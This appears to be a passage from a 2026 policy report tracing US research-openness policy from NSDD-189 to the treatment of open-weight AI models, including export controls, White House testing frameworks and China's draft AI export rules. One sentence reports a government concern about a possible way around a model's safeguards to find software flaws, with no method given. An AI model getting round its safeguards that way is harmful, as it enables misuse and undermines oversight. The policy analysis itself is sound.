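President Ronald Reagan settled the question of openness for most university science on 21 September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

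The White House (1985) promised that the results of such research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controls, the government would classify the work. COGR, an association of research universities, explained in a 2001 handout that agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify research before funding it, so that researchers know the terms in advance.

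NSDD-189 was simpler than the Corson panel's proposal. The panel wanted a grey area in which agencies could limit unclassified research through contracts, but Reagan's directive made classification the main tool for restricting research. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a "milestone". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out a loophole in the directive, which still allowed restrictions under existing laws. Export-control laws already applied to some unclassified technical information.

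American companies and researchers need a licence to send some kinds of technology abroad, and even explaining it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But the Commerce Department's export rules exempt most information and software that is already public. Something posted online counts as public if anyone may read it and pass it on. The rules also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

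Suppose a professor uses a federal grant to develop a better way of training AI models. Under NSDD-189, the funding agency can't restrict the paper unless it classifies the work, and the exemption lets the professor post the paper without an export licence. NSDD-189 doesn't protect a company that pays for its own research, but the company can also publish without a licence. It may need one to send the unpublished method to a partner in China.

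It seems odd that a company may need a licence to tell one foreigner something that it can publish to the whole world without one. The usual justification is that licences are pointless once everyone has the information, and that requiring permission to publish would threaten free speech. The exemption for published information has also mattered for AI, since a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights did not restrict published weights. But the exemption is a regulation, and the government can exclude particular technologies from it.

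### Encryption code

In the 1990s the American government weighed openness against security for encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption would stop them from reading foreign communications.

An earlier dispute over cryptography had ended amicably. Around 1978, the government ordered a researcher in Milwaukee to keep his encryption invention secret. After talks between officials and academics, many cryptographers agreed to send their papers to the NSA for comment when they submitted them for publication. By early 1983 they had sent about 50, and Corson believed the agency had proposed changes to a couple of them. He doubted the arrangement would suit other fields, because cryptography was so small that everyone in it knew each other.

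In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials treated the program as a weapon and told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech.

A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. The government then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, but excluded encryption software from the exemption for published information. Bernstein won again in 1997, and an appeals panel upheld that decision two to one in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory on appeal therefore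 set no binding precedent, though another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

The controls were also failing. People could export encryption code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk, so volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of PGP, a popular encryption program, back into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Under the 2000 rules, programmers could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

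Police and intelligence agencies lost access to some messages, so their fears were reasonable. But banks, shops and ordinary users gained protection as soon as they installed encryption software. Open-weight models rarely help defenders so directly, because people still have to patch the flaws a model finds. Bernstein's legal argument also may not carry over to weights, because people write source code partly for others to read, and nobody can read weights.

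### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The US government had funded both projects, but some officials feared that the papers would show terrorists how to start a pandemic, or encourage laboratories with poor safety to repeat the experiments. The researchers replied that publishing the dangerous mutations would let health authorities watch for them.

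In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Only people with a good reason, such as officials monitoring flu outbreaks, would receive the full papers. But nobody had a system for choosing these people or for stopping leaks. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay. Classification, the main tool under NSDD-189, made little sense because many people without security clearance, some of them abroad, had already seen the results.

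The board reversed itself in March, after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air, and the board had heard new evidence that the findings would help with monitoring. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The American exemption did not protect Fouchier, who worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

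The board had become involved too late, after the teams had finished the experiments and written their papers. In March 2012 the US government told agencies to review risky research on 15 pathogens and toxins while it was being planned or carried out. In a later report on such research, the National Academies listed questions to ask before restricting information, including whether people could get it elsewhere, what materials someone would need to misuse it, and what legitimate users would lose.

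### Research ties with China

By the late 2010s, American officials were less worried about Chinese scientists reading American papers than about researchers with American grants who hid that they also had jobs or funding in China. The National Science Foundation asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that often advises the government on defence, to study the problem.

In *Fundamental Research Security* (December 2019), JASON found misconduct but could not establish how common it was. It recommended that the government reaffirm NSDD-189 and avoid creating new categories of restricted unclassified research. It also recommended that universities and funding agencies treat failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity, like other scientific misconduct. JASON stressed how much American science depended on researchers born abroad.

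President Trump took a similar approach in January 2021 with a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33. It strengthened the rules on disclosing outside jobs and funding, and required universities with large federal grants to run research-security programmes. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) credits NSPM-33 with making American research more secure while keeping it open, but gives no figures to support this.

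The campaign against hidden ties did harm. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted several academics over undisclosed links, and some of the cases failed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but the result is consistent with the Corson panel's earlier warning that restrictions could drive good scientists away.

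In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report. The commission feared that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted tighter checks on researchers with ties to the Chinese military, but regarded open research as an American strength. It preferred controls on chipmaking equipment to broad controls on AI software, much of which was already public. It proposed giving academics publicly funded computing power and data, which would help Americans make better use of research that everyone could read.

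### NSDD-189 in 2026

No president appears to have revoked NSDD-189. COGR described it as still in force in 2001, and AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a later Pentagon memorandum that upholds it. The White House strategy of August 2026 also describes American research as open. The new restrictions mostly concern the people and organisations scientists work with, rather than what scientists publish.

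In January 2026 the Pentagon barred companies on its list of Chinese military companies from receiving fundamental-research awards, according to UNC Research's *January 2026 Federal and Legislative Updates* (2026). It also planned automated vetting of research proposals. Since the 2026 fiscal year, it may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with organisations on a separate list of foreign security concerns. In August it asked 30 American institutions to audit their foreign ties, Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reported. Universities that did not complete the audits risked losing future federal research money.

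Congress wrote the ban on collaboration into a defence law, as AAU explains, so the ban falls under the exception for existing laws that critics had noticed in NSDD-189. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had pressed for tighter rules after finding more than 700 publications with partners linked to China's defence research and industry. Ending such projects cannot take back papers already public, but it could stop Chinese partners from gaining know-how through joint work, which was the Corson panel's main concern about Soviet visitors.

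### The Corson criteria and a modern weight release

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is a good test of the Corson criteria, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The panel wrote about mostly government-funded university research, so its recommendations would not have covered Amazon. But its reasoning about when secrecy helps can still apply to a company.

Ergo's field is clearly moving fast, since closed models had reached its level only about six months earlier. The time from discovery to use is also short, because anyone with suitable chips can run the weights immediately.

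Ergo is dual-use, like any capable language model, and military researchers could adapt it as the ChatBIT team adapted Llama. The weights don't reveal the recipe for training Ergo, so it is debatable whether the release involves production techniques in the panel's sense. But the panel was reassured that published science needs skilled people to turn it into a working product, and weights are already a working product. In this respect they are more like the equipment the Soviet Union was buying than like a journal article, and the panel considered equipment sales a serious source of losses.

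Ergo probably does not meet the criterion of near-term advantage for the rival, because China already had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall. Ergo may be better at some tasks, but it is unlikely to give the Chinese military a significant advantage.

Ergo also fails the **only source** criterion, because several Chinese companies make models of similar ability. The panel would restrict only technologies that met all four criteria, so it would not have restricted Ergo.

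The result could be different for Claude Fable 5.2. No Chinese model matched it on 3 December, and its closest competitors were closed American models. If its lead in skills such as hacking would help the Chinese military, publishing its weights would plausibly meet all four criteria. That would justify withholding the weights only until a Chinese laboratory caught up, which might take less than a year at the recent pace.

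The criteria also leave out criminals and amateurs. A small model that runs on a laptop and helps novices write malware might give China no advantage and so pass the panel's test, even if it did a lot of harm. The case for "security by accomplishment" is also weaker against China than it was against the Soviet Union, because Chinese companies can use new knowledge quickly too, as DeepSeek showed when it followed OpenAI's o1 with R1.

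## How has the United States weighed open weights since 2023?

The Corson panel wanted restrictions on research only where the United States could keep the results from its rival. Since 2023 American officials have had to decide whether that is possible with model weights. Under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, they have left developers free to publish weights, though for different reasons. The only models they have restricted were two closed ones, in June 2026.

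| Date | Decision | Legal force | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NTIA report | Advice to the president | No restriction, but monitor the risks |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation, withdrawn before companies had to comply | Exempt |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy plan for federal agencies | Agencies should encourage them |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies | No separate rule |
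| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Binds agencies | Indirect |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive to Anthropic | Bound Anthropic until officials relaxed it on 30 June | None, since the models were closed |
| 4 August 2026 | Testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | American open-weight models exempt |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Voluntary | No separate rule reported |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on rented chips | Regulation | Makes it harder for Chinese developers to train and run models |

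### The choice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become so. A model that refused to help with a weapon still counted if it had the underlying ability.

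The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, conducted the study. It received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them.

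NTIA thought open weights brought more people into AI research, including those with little money, and weakened the control of a few large developers. They also let users keep their data to themselves. But developers gave up control of the models they released. NTIA worried that rival states would use American weights for military and intelligence work or to build up their own AI industries. It also saw an advantage in having other countries build on American models.

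NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models because it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have stopped much of the research that could provide that evidence. But NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model.

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out how monitoring should work:

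1. **Collect evidence.** The government would test and audit models, fund research, and keep a list of specific risks. Each risk would have early warning signs, a threshold and a set of possible responses.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and measure how far open models trailed closed ones.
3. **Act.** If the added risk clearly outweighed the added benefit, the government could limit a type of model to hosted access, stop its release altogether, or make sites like Hugging Face block the weights. It could also leave the weights alone and restrict something else an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials.

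Suppose the risk is that amateurs will attack people through their web browsers. As a warning sign, officials might track the share of recent Firefox fixes that the best closed model can turn into working attacks, with a threshold of half. Claude Mythos Preview managed 8 of 18, one short of that threshold. If it had managed nine, officials would have had to decide what to do before an open-weight model could do the same.

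NTIA called the time available for such decisions the "policymaking runway". It runs from the day a leading closed model gains an ability to the day an open-weight model matches it, after which a restriction can achieve little. The runway for Mythos Preview's hacking abilities was about seven months, and nearly four had passed before the White House showed companies a testing framework.

The government has done some of what NTIA recommended. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, to do much of the testing, and CAISI has since estimated the lag between American and Chinese models and examined several Chinese open-weight models. But neither administration appears to have published a list of risks with thresholds and responses, which was the central part of the proposal. NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.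 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report came out.

### An export rule that nobody enforced

In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned chips, but it also introduced the first export controls on weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with exceptions for close allies.

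The rule exempted published weights, no matter how much computing was used to train them. The Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at that time. The rule also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a rival could download the open one instead.

The threshold was high enough that Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, fell well under half of it. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train that model. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A capable model can therefore fall far below a threshold based on computing power. NTIA had noticed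 a similar problem with Biden's definition of a dual-use model. Llama 3 8B had too few parameters to meet the definition, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on a number of tests.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, objecting that it burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. The rule's exemption for open weights was therefore a clear statement of policy but never had any practical effect.

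### From tolerance to promotion

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it federal policy to encourage open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports the administration's argument that these models lower costs, help academic research and let organisations use AI without handing sensitive data to a supplier. It also considered leading American open models strategically valuable because they could become global standards.

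Under the plan, developers would still decide whether to publish weights. Its main practical ideas were to make it easier for start-ups and academics to buy computing power and to have NTIA help small businesses adopt open models. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also lists evaluations of foreign models and national-security assessments among the plan's measures.

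NTIA had treated foreign use of American weights as both a risk and an opportunity. The plan emphasized the opportunity much more, although there is still little evidence that a country gains influence when its models are popular. Promoting American open models has also not put them ahead of Chinese ones.

### The order on testing

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview made hacking the administration's main concern about AI. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking skill and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

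A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the country's defences. This is a government-assisted version of a defender-first window. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told them to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

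The order does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or publishing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It also finds no clear source of money for the clearinghouse and warns that government systems holding many details about advanced models could attract attackers.

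Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly about getting the best models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It bears on open weights only indirectly, by directing the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI. In Commey's terms, better protection would lower the rate at which adversaries steal substitutes, and so make keeping a model closed more worthwhile.

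### The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law on 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out using the testing programme to create a compulsory licence. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the requirement covered any foreign person's use of Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

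According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let people use the model for restricted work, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

Commerce backed down in two stages. In a letter dated 26 June, it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and restored Fable 5 worldwide. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. It is unclear from his explanation what had been wrong or what Anthropic changed.

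The legal publication Lawfare calls the directive the first US export control on an AI model, not just on chips. Competitors quickly used it in their advertising. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could download and run. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Lawfare thinks the timing was no coincidence. Nobody can train a large model in a day or two, so the directive can have influenced only when and how these models were released. The advertising also doesn't show that many customers switched.

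Still, the episode gave foreign customers a good reason to want weights of their own. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials' choice between controlling too little, which can strengthen an enemy's military, and controlling too much, which can do equally serious damage at home. The June directive cut off hospitals and allied governments along with any hostile users. Five months later, anyone could download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American government could not make Moonshot apply for a licence.

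### The exemption for open models

In July officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, partly because of the accusations of distillation. According to Lawfare, they discussed adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. They also discussed making American companies legally liable for hosting Chinese models. Microsoft and others published their industry letter on 24 July in response to this pressure.

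Eleven days later, on 4 August, the White House showed its testing framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it did not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American reports that only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability would qualify, and that companies might disagree with the White House about what that term means. Nobody outside the administration can say whether the industry letter led to the exemption.

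On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He argued that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. That argument explains why he preferred a voluntary scheme, but not why the scheme should leave out open models.

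The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were thinking about including open-weight models. Xinhua's account suggests they might do so if an open model made a big advance. That would resemble NTIA's idea of acting at a threshold, but the public does not know where this threshold is.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House said it had no plans to publish the framework. Critics told Nolan (2026) that a private rulebook could let Washington quietly decide which companies get a head start. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that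 remained unanswered, including which models it covers. Conner describes it as a "de facto" licensing system, and some people in the industry also think releasing a model without going through the voluntary review would be risky. Corson complained about similar secrecy in the 1980s, when exporters had to obey rules based on a secret list.

### The autumn accord and the chip rule

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety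 Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

The companies agreed to internal and outside audits, according to Open Magazine. NVIDIA and OpenAI publish some open-weight models, so their auditors could in principle examine how they decide what to release. But an audit of a company's procedures is different from a test that a model must pass before anyone can download it. Amazon, which released Ergo two months after the ceremony, is not one of the six companies.

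The November rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also contains new controls, in force since 19 November. Companies based in China already needed American permission to buy advanced chips, but they could rent them in other countries' data centres. Now anyone exporting advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply significant computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China. Exports to qualifying American-owned customers in those countries are exempt from this requirement. If the rule works, it could delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but it can't affect models already released.

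### Does exempting open models leave a gap?

The White House asks to test closed models but exempts open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released, as they can a closed model. Critics find this hard to defend. Tech Policy Press argues in an article that the review should cover open-weight models. It agrees with the industry that banning them would be a terrible idea, but says the campaign against a ban "overshot its mark". In its view, open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk, because ordinary use of any model, open or closed, creates foreseeable dangers.

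One possible justification for the exemption is that American open models are too weak at hacking to worry about. In December, Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models overall, and the government has presumably tested some of the closed models that were ahead of it then. But this is a reason to set a threshold for hacking ability, which would excuse weak open models without a special exemption and still give the government the early look it needs at strong ones.

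Supporters of open weights worry more about what would happen if the government made American developers hold models back. The think tanks R Street and the Manhattan Institute argue that restrictions would send users to Chinese models. Just Security has warned that export controls would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy open access, slow American innovation and do little about misuse inside the United States. It favors judging each model separately. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should drop export controls that don't work and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

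The prediction about Chinese models is plausible, because developers switch between open models quickly and the best alternatives to an American open model are already Chinese. Holding back an American model that is worse than a free Chinese one would also give little protection, since attackers could use the Chinese one. The argument is much weaker if an American company is about to publish something better than any Chinese model, because users and attackers would have no equal substitute.

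None of this is a strong argument against testing. A review of up to 30 days would have lengthened Ergo's lag from 177 days to at most 207, and only if Amazon had started the review after finishing the model. Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for similar reasons. But a test is useful only if someone acts on the result, and the framework gives officials no power to stop a release. Small developers may also struggle to take part in a secret process designed around the largest companies.

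Testing American open models before release would still leave a larger gap, because the White House has no authority over the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI can test their models after publication, which helps defenders prepare but doesn't prevent anyone from downloading the models.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once they publish. A chokepoint is a stage that users or developers can't easily avoid and that a government can control. Several of the measures American officials have used or considered aim at one:

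| Where the government acts | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | An American company posting dangerous weights | Foreign developers |
| Advanced chips, bought or rented | A foreign laboratory training its next model | Small models and weights that are already public |
| Companies that host models | Use by people without their own machines | Anyone running a private copy |
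| Sales to a named developer | American suppliers helping that developer | Downloads of its existing weights |

To act before publication, Commerce would have to change its exemption for published information. It could do that by regulation, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s. The licence requirement would then apply while the developer still held the only copies.

Chips are a more dependable chokepoint because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Just Security accepts that controls on semiconductor equipment still impose real costs and delays on rivals, but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI when people worldwide share and adapt models. Chip controls can also limit how many customers a developer like Moonshot can serve, but they don't affect the use of a small model that fits on a laptop.

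Few users can run a model like K3 themselves, so most rely on hosting companies. If the United States made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, it would affect many law-abiding customers, but a criminal could still use a foreign host or rent chips under a false name. Liability would therefore do more to reduce American dependence on Chinese models than to stop attacks.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would limit what Americans may send to the company. It would not by itself make it illegal to download K3, because the list does not ban receiving things from a listed company.

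The June directive removed two models worldwide within days through a single letter. It showed that hosted access can be a strong chokepoint, but only for models that nobody except the provider can run.

### Are weights protected speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In the encryption cases, several judges accepted that source code is speech, but American courts have not settled whether weights are too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

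Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights can argue that researchers publish them to share a scientific result, and that other researchers learn by studying them. A licence requirement is also a prior restraint, which means the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

The opposing argument is that weights are closer to a machine than to a text. Nobody reads them, and most people download a model to use it. Even if weights are speech, their function could justify some regulation. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. The government could defend a narrow rule about models' hacking ability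 in the same way, but would have more trouble defending a rule against models that give unwelcome political answers.

Sanctions on Chinese models raise the related open question of whether weights count as "informational materials," a legal category that includes books and films. The president usually imposes sanctions under emergency economic powers, but Congress has barred him from using those powers to block trade in such materials. Federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

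American law already has a precedent for the kind of protection Vagle wants. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board must decide quickly and go to court if it wants to block a film, and that the court must also rule promptly. A similar system for weights might give officials 30 days to test a model, after which they would have to allow its release or persuade a judge that publishing it was dangerous. The judge could hear classified evidence in private, but the developer would need to know enough about the standard to argue that its model met it. The August framework doesn't yet raise this problem, because it is voluntary and exempts open weights. If the White House made the framework compulsory for open weights, a secret threshold would be hard to defend in court.

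## How have China, Britain and the European Union weighed open weights?

The Chinese government, unlike the White House, can make Moonshot or Z.ai hold back a model. It has let their releases go ahead so far, though since October 2026 it has wanted to be told about the most sensitive ones beforehand. Britain and the European Union have few developers of that size, so they mostly have to deal with models that companies elsewhere publish.

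### Why China has promoted open models

Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish weights. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Tech Policy Press that DeepSeek showed start-ups how an open release can help them attract investors and talented staff. Larger companies also became more open. Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing the weights of some of its best ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

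American export controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve customers and train their next model at the same time. Once they publish a model's weights, companies with spare chips can serve those customers, as happened with Kimi K3. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes China's support for open weights as both a hedge against these controls and a help to the country's own AI chips. A Chinese chipmaker can tune its products to a popular open model without the developer's permission.

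Free models may also help Chinese companies sell other products. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. The weights cost almost nothing, but a country needs expensive chips and data centres to use them, which Chinese companies would also like to sell. The comparison is imperfect, because a telephone network can tie its owner to one supplier for years, while K3 runs on American chips.

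The government also wants AI used throughout the Chinese economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan supports open-source AI and encourages universities to give students academic credit for contributing to it. Open weights suit this goal because public bodies can run them privately. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 assistants based on DeepSeek for official paperwork. If Ding was right in 2023 that China was weak at spreading new technologies, free models are one way for it to improve.

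### Xi Jinping's speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi offered four views on how AI should develop internationally. The first was about openness and innovation, but in the second he called for more awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. The government had already used the phrase "open source and openness" in its 2017 AI plan and promised equal emphasis on development and security in its 2023 rules on generative AI. In Webster's view, Beijing insists on both but had not yet decided how to balance them.

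Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, describes proposals for simple licensing of weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that officials considered limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while letting them use the models as services. Officials also wanted to stop Western companies from buying China's most promising start-ups.

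Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases. The best models need costly hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a revolt would still have to reach people on platforms the state monitors closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar prediction from Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who said China may decide that open-weight models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Claude Mythos.

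### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48"). The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

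The annex to the notice describes the AI items in detail. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an online explainer, quotes many of the annex's thresholds. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes some of the other items.

| AI technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Licence |
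| Advanced agent systems, with thresholds such as 60 agents working at once | Licence |
| AI-assisted searches for software flaws | Licence |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Ban |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Ban |
| Agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |

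"Core data", a category in a 2021 Chinese law, covers data that matter to national security or vital parts of the economy.

A large model needs a licence if it meets any of the three tests in the first row. A new model as big as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the size test. The ranking test matters for capable models that have fewer parameters or take less computing power to train. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters and took about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations to train, but it would probably have ranked in the top ten when it came out. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold but had no ranking test. The draft uses a model's rank at the time of export, so a developer can't be sure months in advance whether the model will need a licence.

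#### Why online services are excluded

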